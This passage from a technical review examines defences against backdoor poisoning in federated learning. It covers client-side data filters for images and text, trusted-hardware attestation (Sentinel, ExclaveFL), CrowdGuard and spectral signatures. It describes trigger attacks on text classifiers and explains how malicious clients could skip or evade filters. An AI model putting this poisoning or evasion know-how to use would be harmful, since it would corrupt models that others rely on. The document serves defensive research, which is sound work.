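| FoolsGold | 18.5 | 82.6 | 19.7 | 84.5 |
| Krum | 3.5 | 81.5 | 5.5 | 82.7 |
| Joint clustering | 4.3 | 86.2 | 7.7 | 85.8 |

Krum stopped slightly more attacks on both datasets, while joint clustering kept clean accuracy three to five points higher. This supports the claim that a filter wastes less honest data than a rule that throws away whole updates. But all four defences did poorly on the digits, which small networks normally classify with more than 98% accuracy, so the models may not have finished training.

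Even when 75% of the participating clients were malicious, attack success on the digits rose only to 9.4%, though clean accuracy fell to 80.7%. A data filter checks individual examples, so unlike Krum, it doesn't need most clients to be honest, but it works only if the malicious clients run it as instructed.

*Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* describes a later method, FedDiv, in which the clients train a common filter themselves and the server aggregates it the same way it aggregates the shared model.

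### FL-PBM: finding the suspicious group

FL-PBM, which Wehbi and colleagues published in March 2026, is the most detailed recent proposal for images. Clients can use it without exchanging anything with each other, and they need neither clean reference data nor examples of the trigger. The two defences just described are several years older, although Wehbi and colleagues present FL-PBM as one of the first methods to clean data on the client before training. In their review of earlier work, they also mention a 2022 defence that combined sanitisation on the client with robust aggregation.

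The client handles one class at a time, for example all its images labelled "speed limit". If some of them are really stop signs with a trigger, the class contains two kinds of image, and the filter tries to separate them without being given labels that show which images have the trigger.

The method first adds a harmless mark to the images of the class. This mark is supposed to give the images a common baseline and make irregularities easier to see. The client removes it before training.

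Next it simplifies the images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, too many for reliable grouping when a class has only 100 examples. Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the few directions in which the images differ most. It starts from the average image $\mu$ and computes how the pixels vary together:

$$C = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}(x-\mu)(x-\mu)^{\top}$$

The principal components are the vectors $\phi$ that satisfy $C\phi = \lambda\phi$, where a larger $\lambda$ means that the images vary more in that direction. If the signs differ mainly in brightness, for instance, the first component will roughly measure brightness. The client keeps the components with the largest $\lambda$ as the columns of a matrix $\phi_k$ and describes each image by

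$$z = \phi_k^{\top}x$$

In FL-PBM, $z$ has two entries, so each image becomes a point on a plane.

The client then fits a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the points as coming from two overlapping clouds. Each cloud is a bell-shaped distribution with its own centre $\mu_q$, spread $\Sigma_q$ and share $\pi_q$ of the points:

$$p(z) = \pi_1\,\mathcal{N}(z \mid \mu_1, \Sigma_1) + \pi_2\,\mathcal{N}(z \mid \mu_2, \Sigma_2)$$

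Each image goes to the cloud for which $\pi_q\,\mathcal{N}(z \mid \mu_q, \Sigma_q)$ is larger. For a one-dimensional example, suppose that 70% of the images lie around 0 and 30% around 10, both with a standard deviation of 2. For an image at 4, the two values are in the ratio of $0.7 \times e^{-2}$ to $0.3 \times e^{-4.5}$, or about 0.095 to 0.003, so the image goes to the first cloud. Unlike k-means, the method accounts for one cloud being wider or holding more images than the other.

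The client treats the larger group as honest and the smaller one as suspicious. This assumes that the attacker has poisoned less than half of the images in a class, and it can fail when that isn't true.

### The silhouette threshold

A mixture of two clouds will usually split any set of images into two groups, including a class with no poisoned images at all. Before the client acts on the split, it therefore checks how distinct the groups are. For each image $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other images in its own group and $b(i)$ its average distance to those in the other group. The silhouette value is

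$$s(i) = \frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}}$$

A value near 1 means the image clearly belongs to its own group, and a value near 0 means it lies between the two groups. The client accepts the split only if the average over all images is above 0.9.

That requirement is very strict. In the one-dimensional example, the average distance from an image to others in its own group is about 2.3, and to those in the other group about 10, which gives a silhouette value of roughly 0.77. The client would reject this split even though the two groups hardly overlap. The split would pass only if the centres were about 11 standard deviations apart instead of five.

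A strict threshold protects honest clients from losing ordinary images, but it should also let faint triggers through. Wehbi and colleagues don't say how often the groups in their experiments reached 0.9 or what a client does when they fall short, and the printed algorithm has no branch for that case. The client could train on the whole class, which would leave the poisoned images in, or discard the smaller group anyway, which would make the threshold irrelevant.

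### Removal and blurring

Once the client has accepted a split, it deletes the suspicious group. Some poisoned images may be in the larger group, so the client also takes the images there that look most like the deleted ones and blurs only the parts where a trigger might be.

To locate the trigger, the client runs a second PCA on the pixels of the deleted images and takes the first component, $PC_1$. It combines the colour channels $c$ at each position and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1:

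$$r(h,w) = \sqrt{\sum_c PC_1(c,h,w)^2}, \qquad S(h,w) = \frac{r(h,w)-\min r}{\max r-\min r}$$

Positions where $S$ exceeds a set threshold form a mask $M$, which is 1 inside the suspected trigger area and 0 elsewhere.

The client then measures how far each kept image $p$ lies from the centre of the deleted group and selects a fixed share of the nearest ones. If $d_p$ is that distance and $d_{\max}$ is the largest among the selected images, the strength of the blur is

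$$\sigma_p = \sigma_{\min} + \left(1-\frac{d_p}{d_{\max}}\right)(\sigma_{\max}-\sigma_{\min})$$

With blur strengths between 0.5 and 2.5 pixels, three selected images at distances of 2, 5 and 8 would get strengths of 2.0, 1.25 and 0.5. Finally, the client replaces the masked area with its blurred version:

$$I' = (1-M)\,I + M\,(G_{\sigma_p} \star I)$$

Here $G_{\sigma_p} \star I$ is the image after a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. A small, sharp triangle becomes a smudge, while the rest of the sign stays legible. Blurring doesn't change the image's label, so if the client only blurs a poisoned image, the model still learns from a false label, but the link between that label and the trigger is weaker.

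Two of these steps are hard to reconcile with how PCA works. PCA subtracts the average image, so if the client adds identical values to every image of a class, they cancel out and the components stay the same. If the mark covers pixels completely, those pixels become identical and drop out of the analysis. It is unclear what the harmless mark contributes in either case.

The search for the trigger has a similar problem. The first component shows where the deleted images differ most, while Wehbi and colleagues expect it to reveal the pattern those images share. A trigger that looks the same in every image varies very little, so it would probably stand out only if the deleted group also contained unmarked images or if the program skipped the subtraction.

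### Tests on traffic signs

Wehbi and colleagues tested FL-PBM on German and Belgian traffic signs, using the ten classes with the most images from each collection. They trained LeNet-5, a small early image network, for 200 rounds. In every round, 30% of the selected clients were malicious. These clients put a half-transparent triangle with five-pixel sides in the corner of 30 to 70% of the images from the class they attacked.

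In the IID tests, each client held 150 images per class of the German signs or 30 per class of the Belgian ones. In the non-IID tests, each client held images from only three to six of the German classes or three or four of the Belgian ones. In these tests, the server selected 40 of 100 clients per round for the German signs and 20 of 100 for the Belgian ones. The researchers tested two attacks on the four datasets, one with a single trigger and one with several triggers for the same target class.

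They compared FL-PBM with plain FedAvg and two other defences, LPSF and RDFL. LPSF prunes weak connections from the network. RDFL groups the clients' models by similarity, removes suspicious ones, clips the rest and adds noise. Neither defence is among the server rules in Dao and colleagues' benchmark.

The paper plots its results as curves and gives approximate figures in the text. It reports end-of-training values only for FL-PBM. For the other methods, the table uses the latest figure in the text, which comes from round 100 or, where marked †, from the early rounds. Each cell shows attack success, then clean accuracy, in per cent.

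| Signs and data | Triggers | FedAvg | LPSF | RDFL | FL-PBM, round 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, IID | one | over 90 / 91 | 60 / under 90 | 20 / 94 | 5 / over 93 |
| German, IID | several | over 90 / 93 | 60 / 87† | 30 / 96 | under 5 / over 93 |
| German, non-IID | one | 100 / 90 | 55 / 89† | 40† / 32 | 0 / 90 |
| German, non-IID | several | over 90† / under 30† | 70† / under 50† | 45† / 55† | 0 / over 86 |
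| Belgian, IID | one | over 80† / under 80† | 60† / under 50† | 40† / 97† | 0 / over 97 (round 100) |
| Belgian, IID | several | over 80† / 80† | 68† / over 95† | 45† / 70† | 0 / over 96 |
| Belgian, non-IID | one | over 90† / 60† | 80† / 95† | under 20† / 55† | 0 / 89 |
| Belgian, non-IID | several | over 90† / 62† | 60† / not stated | 35† / 65† | 0 / 86 |

FL-PBM kept the attack success rate at about 5% or less in all eight settings, while under plain averaging the attack almost always succeeded. No server rule in Dao and colleagues' tests did as well across the attacks without ruining the model, although those tests used different datasets and attacks. Most of the remaining attack successes may be ordinary misclassifications.

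The other methods' clean accuracy looks worse in the table than it was, because a model in its early rounds has not learned much. The methods are closer when compared at the same stage of training. Early in training on the German IID data with several triggers, RDFL's attack success rate was near zero, while FL-PBM's was below 15%. On the Belgian non-IID data with one trigger, RDFL's rate was below 20% and FL-PBM's was below 40%. FL-PBM did better than RDFL later in training. According to the paper's conclusion, RDFL's attack success rate was between 29 and 80%, and LPSF's was mostly between 50 and 70%.

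Clean accuracy is harder to judge. Wehbi and colleagues claim in their abstract that it exceeded 90% in most experiments, but only the four IID settings are clearly above that level, and the non-IID settings ended between 86 and 90%. The filter may have removed useful images from clients with few examples, or the uneven data may have been harder for the model to learn. They report no run without attackers, which would have shown how much the filter lowers accuracy.

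The researchers also don't report what share of the poisoned images the filter caught or how many clean ones it deleted by mistake, though they could easily have measured both because they planted the poison themselves. They don't test the steps separately either. The low attack success could come almost entirely from deleting the smaller group, in which case the harmless mark and the blurring would be unnecessary. Given the doubts about how those two steps work, testing the steps separately would be the most important addition to the experiment.

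### A text filter in three phases

Blurring has no direct equivalent for text, so Chen and Li look for unnatural language. Their filter has three phases, each aimed at a different kind of trigger, and all use counting simple enough for a phone. The computation grows in proportion to the amount of text on the client.

The first phase gives every text a readability score, the Flesch Reading Ease. Long sentences and long words lower the score:

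$$\text{FRE} = 206.835 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

One of the paper's example texts is "Final verdict: you've seen it all before." It has one sentence, seven words and ten syllables, so its score is

$$206.835 - 1.015 \times 7 - 84.6 \times \frac{10}{7} \approx 78.9$$

The client computes the average and standard deviation of its scores and removes texts that score too far below the average, for instance by more than two standard deviations. Chen and Li expect this to catch garbled words, machine-generated templates and distorted style.

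In the second phase, the client sets aside more than 150 very common words, such as articles and prepositions, and counts the others to find any that occur far more often than the rest. It alters texts containing these words with a probability of 60%, mostly by substituting a synonym and otherwise by inserting or deleting a word at random. These changes are meant to break single-word triggers while preserving most of the text's meaning.

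The third phase does the same for sequences of words, called n-grams. A phrase can be suspiciously frequent even when each of its words is ordinary. The client ranks its texts by how many such phrases they contain and removes those with the most, up to a default limit of 10% of its data. The limit protects people who write in an unusual way or whose work makes them repeat certain phrases.

### What the text filter achieved

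Chen and Li tested the filter on five collections of short texts, with ten clients, four of which took part in each round. They used three attacks. BadNet inserts rare letter combinations such as "cf", AddSent inserts a fixed phrase about watching a 3D film, and Style rewrites the whole text in the manner of the Bible. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded without the filter and with all three of its phases.

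| Texts | BadNet | AddSent | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews | 100 → 8.9 | 99.1 → 33.1 | 81.7 → 48.0 |
| Sentiment140, tweets | 99.9 → 26.0 | 96.5 → 41.6 | 79.9 → 50.3 |
| Review, product reviews | 91.0 → 9.9 | 100 → 8.8 | 79.2 → 40.0 |
| Yelp, business reviews | 98.6 → 5.1 | 98.0 → 5.1 | 81.6 → 43.2 |
| AG News | 97.1 → 10.0 | 100 → 10.3 | 84.9 → 52.1 |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.1 percentage points, and in several tests it rose slightly, perhaps because the filter also removed low-quality text. An attack success rate of 10% may mean that no backdoor is left, since a model with 90% accuracy also misclassifies about a tenth of ordinary texts. Accuracy on the tweets is only about 79%, so an attack success rate of 26% is not far above the ordinary error rate of about 21%.

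The filter was much less effective against the Style attack, which still succeeded in 40 to 52% of cases. Chen and Li explain that a rewritten text can stay fluent without repeating any particular word or phrase, so the three phases have little to detect. Phrase counting alone lowered the attack's success rate by at most 7.1 points, and by only one point on AG News.

The readability phase raises a question about the other results too. Inserting "cf" and "mm" brings the example text to nine words and, if each insertion counts as one syllable, 12 syllables. This raises its score from 78.9 to 84.9, so the poisoned version seems easier to read than the original. The biblical version, with 12 words and 15 syllables, scores 88.9. Only the version with the inserted film phrase scores lower than the original, at 74.8 if "3D" counts as two syllables.

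These examples are typical. In a sentence of 20 words with 30 syllables, adding "cf" raises the score from 59.6 to 60.6, because shortening the average word raises the score more than lengthening the sentence lowers it. A filter that removes the texts with the lowest scores should therefore tend to miss BadNet. Yet Chen and Li report that this phase alone cut BadNet's success on the product reviews from 91.0% to 8.5%. Their software may count syllables differently, or something other than readability may have produced the drop.

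The first phase can also remove only a limited share of a client's texts. No more than a fifth of any set of numbers can lie two or more standard deviations below the average, and in a bell-shaped distribution, about 2% do. If an attacker poisons half of a client's texts, most of the poisoned texts will survive this phase. Chen and Li do not state the share of poisoned texts or the number of malicious clients, so readers cannot tell how close their tests came to this limit.

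Combining phases also sometimes worked less well against AddSent than using one alone. On Yelp, readability alone cut AddSent to 9.8% and word frequency alone to 11.5%, but the two together left it at 55.0%. On the film reviews, phrase counting alone cut it to 18.8%, while all three phases cut it only to 33.1%. Chen and Li nevertheless conclude that the full combination works significantly better than any part of it.

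Chance may explain some of this. With no defence, the success rate of AddSent on tweets ranges from 81.8% to 99.9% across the paper's tables, so moderate differences between defended runs are hard to interpret. The large reductions for inserted words and phrases are probably real, since they recur across datasets and combinations. The results don't show which phase a client could leave out.

Chen and Li suggest that the filter could also protect keyboards, customer-service systems and medical text analysis. They propose simpler measures, such as word length and repeated character sequences, for languages and dialects that the readability formula doesn't suit. However, they tested only text classification, and they left for future work the problem of triggers designed to keep readability and word frequencies normal.

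## Whether a malicious client can be made to run the filter

In the tests of FL-PBM, malicious clients add triggers to their photographs and then run a filter that deletes the triggers. Real attackers have no reason to run the filter, and critics of client-side sanitisation object that nobody can force them to.

The objection rests on three premises:

1. The operator of a malicious client controls the software and the data on its device.
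2. The filter is part of that software.
3. The server receives only an update, which does not reveal whether the filter ran.

If all three hold, the operator can skip the filter, set its threshold so high that it removes nothing, or let it finish and then add the marked photographs. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about defences in general. Data filtering relies on the data owner to run it, and robust aggregation relies on the server operator. Either party can deviate without the others noticing.

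### Clients the objection does not cover

Against model poisoning the objection is decisive, since an operator who writes the update itself doesn't even need to switch the filter off.

Whether a malicious operator who tampers only with data can be made to run the filter depends on whether it can change the software. If it can, it will remove the filter once one is added, even if it had no need to change the software before. But some attackers can't. The owner of a locked phone, for example, may be able to take misleading pictures and label them falsely but not alter the app that trains on them. The filter then runs anyway, and the attack has to get past it.

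The objection doesn't apply to an honest client with poisoned data, because it will run the filter willingly. FL-PBM's low attack success rates are therefore best read as results for such clients. They apply to malicious clients only if something forces those clients to run the filter.

*Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* accepts local sanitisation only in cross-silo federations with strong authentication, and warns that even this arrangement assumes trustworthy clients. The restriction is partly sensible, because authentication keeps strangers out and stops one attacker from posing as many clients. An identified hospital can also sign a contract, submit to an inspection and lose its membership, none of which works for an anonymous phone owner.

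But authentication proves only which hospital sent an update, not what the hospital did to its data. An intruder who has taken over the hospital's computers can send updates under its name. The restriction also seems too narrow for honest clients, since a phone with contaminated data would benefit from a filter too, even without being authenticated.

### How trusted hardware could enforce the filter

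To deal with malicious clients, advocates of client-side sanitisation propose running the filter in a trusted execution environment, which uses memory encryption, access controls and integrity checks to shield a program from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and its administrator. Intel, AMD and Arm make processors with such environments, and Nvidia's H100 graphics processors have a comparable mode, so large models can be trained inside one.

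Shielding alone doesn't help the server, which can't see whether a client has used it. The proof comes from remote attestation. For a fleet that has to filter its photographs before training, it could work like this:

1. The federation's operator publishes an approved program that filters the data and then trains on what is left. It also computes the program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
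2. The fleet loads the program into its trusted environment, and the processor computes the hash of what it has loaded.
3. The server sends a challenge, a random number for this round only.
4. The program filters the photographs, trains the model and produces an update.
5. The processor signs the program's hash, the update and the challenge with a key that the fleet's operator cannot read.
6. The server checks the key against the manufacturer's certificate, compares the hash with the expected one and confirms the challenge. It accepts the update only if everything matches.

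If an operator deletes the filter, the program's hash changes. Altering the update after signing invalidates the signature, and if the operator resends an earlier harmless update, it contains the wrong challenge.

The proof has to cover every step from the photographs to the update. If only the filter ran in the trusted environment, the operator could obtain a valid signature for the filtering and then train on the unfiltered photographs outside it.

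Wehbi and colleagues designed FL-PBM for a trusted environment, but in their algorithm the client filters its data, trains and sends the model to the server without any signed proof. They don't specify whether training also takes place in the trusted environment. They report no trusted hardware, attestation or measurement of the extra running time in their experiments, and none of the simulated clients tries to bypass the filter. They therefore assume that the filter can be enforced, and the evidence for this has to come from other systems.

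### Sentinel's record of a training run

Trusted environments on small devices are often too small for a full training run. Some earlier schemes cut the training down to fit, and one repeated only part of it inside the environment as a check. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, leave the training outside and put only a recorder inside. They intend their system, Sentinel, for military and other critical uses, where an enemy might break into the software of a sensor or drone.

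The recorder logs the route that execution takes through the training program, including every function call, return and branch. It also monitors the important variables. The learning rate, the batch size and the loaded dataset become read-only before training begins. The weights, the gradients and the loss have to change during training, so the recorder notes which operations change them. At the end of the round, the trusted environment signs everything together:

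$$\sigma_i = \text{Sign}_{sk_i}\big(H(CF_i,\, CV_i,\, \Delta_i,\, ch_i)\big)$$

Here $CF_i$ is client $i$'s record of the route, $CV_i$ its record of the variables, $\Delta_i$ its update and $ch_i$ the server's challenge. $H$ is a hash function, and $sk_i$ is the signing key in the client's hardware.

The server compares the route with the one the program should take. It also checks that each variable changed for a legitimate reason. For example, only the optimiser, the routine that applies the gradients, may change the weights. If the server finds a mismatch, it excludes the update from that round's average. It doesn't have to assess whether the update looks unusual, as it would with Krum or FLAME.

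### Sentinel's results

Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 clients for 30 rounds on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Each client had examples of all ten classes in the IID tests and of a random half of the classes in the non-IID tests. They used two backdoor attacks. One redirects the running program to a malicious optimiser, and the other replaces the honest update with a malicious one without changing the program's execution path.

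The table gives attack success rates as percentages. Bulyan is a server rule that selects several updates with Krum and then takes a trimmed mean of them.

| Attack and data | FedAvg | Krum | Median | Trimmed mean | Bulyan | FLTrust | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious optimiser, clothing, IID | 8.4 | 97.8 | 44.1 | 43.9 | 71.2 | 39.6 | 0.0 |
| Malicious optimiser, clothing, non-IID | 18.4 | 99.5 | 59.0 | 55.0 | 81.0 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
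| Malicious optimiser, CIFAR-10, IID | 25.9 | 99.5 | 44.3 | 35.7 | 66.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Malicious optimiser, CIFAR-10, non-IID | 38.5 | 99.9 | 59.5 | 44.0 | 76.0 | 28.3 | 0.0 |
| Replaced update, clothing, IID | 57.8 | 98.7 | 77.9 | 67.5 | 85.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Replaced update, clothing, non-IID | 70.5 | 99.8 | 89.5 | 80.0 | 93.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Replaced update, CIFAR-10, IID | 55.3 | 97.9 | 81.2 | 54.8 | 89.1 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
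| Replaced update, CIFAR-10, non-IID | 67.8 | 99.9 | 93.0 | 69.0 | 95.0 | 26.5 | 0.0 |

Sentinel stopped both attacks completely, and its clean accuracy stayed within 2.5 percentage points of FedAvg's. Most of the server rules did worse than no defence. This is weaker evidence against those rules than it seems, because the researchers derived both attacks from one that others had designed to defeat Krum, which Bulyan contains.

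Non-IID data raised the attack success rate for FedAvg and every server rule in all four comparisons. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the rules' inability to separate malicious updates from honest but unusual ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because FedAvg doesn't try to separate them and its rates also rose, by 10 to 13 points. The median's rates rose only slightly more, by 12 to 15 points. FLTrust's results on CIFAR-10 fit the explanation better, with increases of 21 and 27 points.

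The perfect score of 0.0% in all eight tests may mean that the researchers tested very few triggered images. A model with 65% accuracy gets about a third of its answers wrong. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 4% of triggered images would land in the target class even without a backdoor. The paper also doesn't state what share of the clients was malicious. In a separate set of results, for attacks that try to ruin the model, it reports an accuracy of 88.5% for Krum on CIFAR-10, which is probably a mistake because no other method in the same test exceeds 69%.

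Still, Sentinel's success is plausible, because both attacks do exactly what its recorder is designed to detect. Neither attack uses poisoned training data. Security researchers call the second a "data-only" attack, where "data" means values in the running program's memory, not the training photographs.

If a fleet pastes yellow squares onto its photographs before Sentinel loads them, Sentinel will lock the marked photographs against changes and record that training ran correctly, and the server will accept the update. Zhang and colleagues present Sentinel as a defence against both model and data poisoning, but their 0% result does not cover data poisoned before the program loaded it.

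### The cost of recording, and the attacker it assumes

To measure the recorder's overhead, the researchers trained several models on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, for one pass over 64, 128 or 256 examples. The recorder increased running time by 8.7 to 20.0% and memory use by less than 1%. One pass over 256 CIFAR-10 images with MobileNetV3, a network designed for phones, took 18.2 seconds with the recorder and 15.2 without it. The server needed at most 6.3 milliseconds to check a record.

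The size of the records could become a bigger problem than the running time. For MobileNetV3, the record grew from 29 kilobytes for 64 images to 119 kilobytes for 256, or roughly half a kilobyte per image. At that rate, a fleet of clients that trained for five passes over 10,000 photographs would send about 23 megabytes of records in a round. Zhang and colleagues chose to send the full route, which is quicker to check than a compressed one, because they expect training on each client to be short.

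Sentinel also assumes a weaker attacker than the objection does. Its attacker breaks into the device through a software flaw, while the privileged code that manages the device's memory remains trustworthy. Attacks that require physical access are outside the main design. These assumptions are reasonable for a drone that an enemy has hacked remotely, but much less reasonable for a fleet operator who owns the computer, administers it and can open the case.

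### ExclaveFL and the missing filter

ExclaveFL, an older system that researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft described in December 2024, deals with such owners directly. Guo and colleagues begin with two weaknesses of earlier proposals, which placed a client's entire training software in one trusted environment. First, attestation covered the software but not the datasets or the updates, so a client could swap its dataset between rounds unnoticed. Second, the proposals depended on secret keys in the environment's memory. An attacker who extracted a key, for instance by observing how the program accesses memory, could impersonate the trusted environment and sign anything.

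The researchers therefore propose an "exclave", a trusted environment that guarantees that a program runs unaltered but does not try to keep its memory secret. The only secret is the hardware's signing key, which is kept in a separate security processor. No manufacturer offered exclaves at the time, so they built their prototype on AMD processors with an existing kind of trusted environment.

Each step of a round runs in its own exclave, and the hardware signs the hash of the step's code, its inputs and its outputs. To fingerprint a dataset, the client hashes each block of data, then repeatedly hashes the results together in pairs until one value, called a commitment, is left. Changing a single photograph changes the commitment, but nobody can work out the photographs from it.

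After training, an auditor collects the signed statements and draws an arrow between two steps $v_1$ and $v_2$ whenever one used what the other produced:

$$v_1.\text{in} \cap v_2.\text{out} \neq \emptyset$$

Suppose a federation requires filtering. The fleet's filter takes a dataset with commitment A and outputs a cleaned one with commitment B, so the training step should list B among its inputs. If the fleet runs the filter but trains on the original photographs, the training step lists A, and the expected arrow from training back to the filter is missing. The auditor can detect this bypass without seeing any photographs. Guo and colleagues describe the same check for a step that adds privacy noise, and they mention outlier removal as another step that an honest client might want to prove.

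ExclaveFL is close to what client-side sanitisation needs, and closer than Sentinel, whose published design has no filter. But its reported experiments all measure speed, and the claim that it detects a wide range of attacks rests on an analysis of how it would catch them. The audit also comes after training, when a backdoor may already be in the model. Auditing after training suits hospitals or banks, which can hold each other responsible, better than it suits phones.

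With four clients, ExclaveFL slowed training by 5 to 9% for medium-sized and large models, including GPT-2, and by 29% for LeNet, a small image network. Small models slow down more because they spend so little time training that the fixed overhead is a large share of the total. Wehbi and colleagues tested FL-PBM on a version of LeNet, so training in a trusted version of their set-up might slow by closer to 29%.

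Trusted hardware can itself have flaws. Guo and colleagues mention two published attacks that undermined the integrity of AMD's trusted environments. According to AMD, one did not affect the version they used, and a change to the Linux kernel dealt with the other. Guo and colleagues consider attacks on integrity rarer than attacks that leak secrets, which exclaves can tolerate. An operator who relies on attestation must still trust the manufacturer to find and repair new flaws before attackers use them.

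### A true record of false data

Neither system can establish that a photograph's label is correct, because attestation proves only which program ran, on which input, and with what output.

ExclaveFL comes closest to detecting poisoned data, because an auditor can compare a dataset's commitment with the expected one. If the fleet marks its photographs after someone trustworthy has approved the dataset, the two no longer match. But if the fleet marked them before the first commitment, the expected commitment was itself computed from the poisoned dataset, so the two match.

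*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2024) reports the same limit in a different task. Clients use a trusted program to test other clients' models on local data and vote on which ones look suspicious. The server can verify the program, but a malicious client can still produce a false vote by feeding it manipulated data. The paper concludes that the trusted environment keeps the models confidential but does not prevent false votes.

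Trusted hardware therefore answers only part of the objection. If it works, it stops a malicious client from controlling the software but not the data. The client can no longer skip the filter, enlarge its update for model replacement, or choose which parameters to train, as Neurotoxin does. A3FL also becomes harder, because it fits its trigger to each new shared model, and changing the dataset would change the commitment. Checking the commitment works for a fixed archive of hospital scans, but it works badly for a keyboard, whose data change every day even when the client is honest.

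When hardware enforces the filter, a malicious client can still poison its data. This attack is weaker but can still do considerable harm, as Lian and colleagues' tests on easy image datasets and the data-only version of the rare-input attack showed. Only the filter guards against it, so the filter's ability to recognise poisoned examples matters more under hardware enforcement. No test described here has combined a filter, enforced execution and an attacker who tries to get past both.

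Attestation also limits which clients can take part. Rieger and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect trusted environments from hospitals and similar institutions with powerful computers, and design mainly for them. A federation of phones that required attestation would lose every device without the right hardware, along with the data on it.

### Defences that honest clients run

Defenders can also ask more of honest clients, which usually send most of the updates, instead of trying to control malicious ones. If honest clients can teach the shared model to ignore a trigger, or help the server find the attackers, the attackers don't need to run any defence themselves.

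There is indirect evidence that this can work. Wang and colleagues' rare-input attack weakened when honest clients held some of the same inputs with correct labels. In practice, honest clients don't know which inputs the attacker has chosen. In a defence called FLIP, they use the model to search for small patterns that push many images into one class, then add those patterns to their own images and train on them with the correct labels. How well FLIP works depends on how closely the patterns they find resemble the real trigger. It should work better against small patches than against images of Southwest planes, which have no added pattern to find. The A3FL attack is also a direct challenge to FLIP, because the attacker prepares the trigger for a model trained to resist it.

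Lockdown, another defence of this type, restricts each client's training to part of the network and later removes parameters that few clients have chosen to train. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* describes a method, named after white blood cells, for making backdoors less persistent. Honest training can't correct a parameter that makes no difference to an honest client's loss, so an attack's effect on that parameter can last indefinitely. The method has honest clients disturb such parameters during their own training. The Neurotoxin attack exploits a similar gap by placing a backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change.

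CrowdGuard has honest clients check models for backdoors. It assumes that a backdoor changes how a network processes even ordinary images. An attacker can train a model to give the right answers on unmarked stop signs, but some neurons in the layers between input and output must still behave differently for the trigger to work. Honest clients can look for these differences using their own photographs, without an example of the trigger.

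In each round, the clients train as usual and send their encrypted models to a trusted environment on the server. The server passes all the models to trusted environments on the clients, where a program runs each client's own data through every model and through the previous shared model. The program records the output of every layer, because an attacker could hide the backdoor in any layer left unchecked.

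For each image and layer, the program measures how far a model's output lies from that of the shared model. It does this twice, once by the angle between the outputs and once by the straight-line distance. Let $d_m$ be the result for model $m$ and $d_{\text{own}}$ the result for the client's own model, which the client assumes to be clean. The program computes

$$r_m = \frac{d_m}{d_{\text{own}}}, \qquad h_m = \text{sign}(r_m - 1)\,(r_m - 1)^2$$

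Suppose a client's own model has a distance of 0.20, another honest model 0.22 and a poisoned one 0.30. The ratios to the client's own distance are 1.1 and 1.5, which exceed 1 by 0.1 and 0.5. Squaring these excesses gives $h$ values of 0.01 and 0.25, so a fivefold difference becomes a twenty-five-fold one. The program averages these values separately for each label, because images with the same label pass through the network in similar ways.

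It then uses principal component analysis, the technique that FL-PBM applies to images, to reduce each model's values to a single number. If fewer than half of the models are poisoned, the middle number should belong to an honest model. When all models are honest, the numbers above the middle should be spread out much like those below it. The program compares the two sides with three statistical tests and looks for outliers. If it finds a significant difference, it sorts the models into two groups, removes the smaller group and tests again. This repetition lets it find several different backdoors in one round.

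Finally, each client sends the server a list of votes on which models are clean. Malicious clients will send some false lists, and honest clients also make mistakes. Under a simple majority vote with six honest clients and five malicious ones, a single honest mistake would give a poisoned model six votes to five. The server therefore groups similar lists and discards the smaller group before counting votes. If the five malicious clients vote alike, the server discards their lists, and the remaining six clients reject the model by five votes to one.

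Rieger and colleagues report that CrowdGuard identified every poisoned model and removed no honest ones across a wide range of tests, including tests with non-IID data and attackers who knew the defence. Checking 20 models took a client 29.5 seconds on average. CrowdGuard's results need an independent check, because FLAME's original paper also reported near-complete success and the BackFed tests did not reproduce it.

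The design addresses two of the complaints against server rules. It tests models on real data from many clients, so an honest client with unusual training data has a better chance of having its model accepted, and the server's operator never sees an individual model. However, it requires a lot of communication, because every inspecting client has to receive every model. With 20 clients, that is about 400 transfers a round, which hospitals could probably handle but phones could not.

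CrowdGuard also works only if fewer than half of the clients are malicious, an assumption that client-side filters avoid. Guo and colleagues' guarantee that each client ran the prescribed steps holds however many clients are malicious, but each client can still choose its photographs.

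## Whether poisoned examples can be told apart within one client's data

If hardware forces a client to run the filter, the defence depends on what the filter can recognise. FL-PBM looks for a small group of images that differ from the rest of their class, and Chen and Li's text filter looks for odd wording and repeated phrases. Both assume that poisoned examples look different from clean ones. This assumption comes from research on centralised training, where one party holds all the data.

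### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for poisoned images by examining a trained network's representations, the lists of numbers it computes from images before assigning labels. If the network has learned that a yellow square means "speed limit", the square should strongly affect the representation, because it is enough to determine the label. The representations of stop signs with the square should then differ from those of genuine speed-limit signs, even though both are labelled "speed limit".

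The defender first trains a network on the suspect data. For each label, the defender takes the representations $R(x_i)$ of all the examples, subtracts their average $\hat{R}$, and finds the direction $v$ in which they vary most. Each example's outlier score is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

$$\tau_i = \left((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\right)^2$$

Suppose 90 clean images lie at 0 along $v$ and 10 poisoned images lie at 10. The average is 1, so each clean image scores 1 and each poisoned image scores 81. The defender removes the highest-scoring images and trains a new network on the rest. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images the defender expects.

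Tran and colleagues also worked out how far apart the two groups must be. Let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the average representations of clean and poisoned examples, let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share, which must be below one half, and let $\sigma^2$ be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The method can separate the groups if

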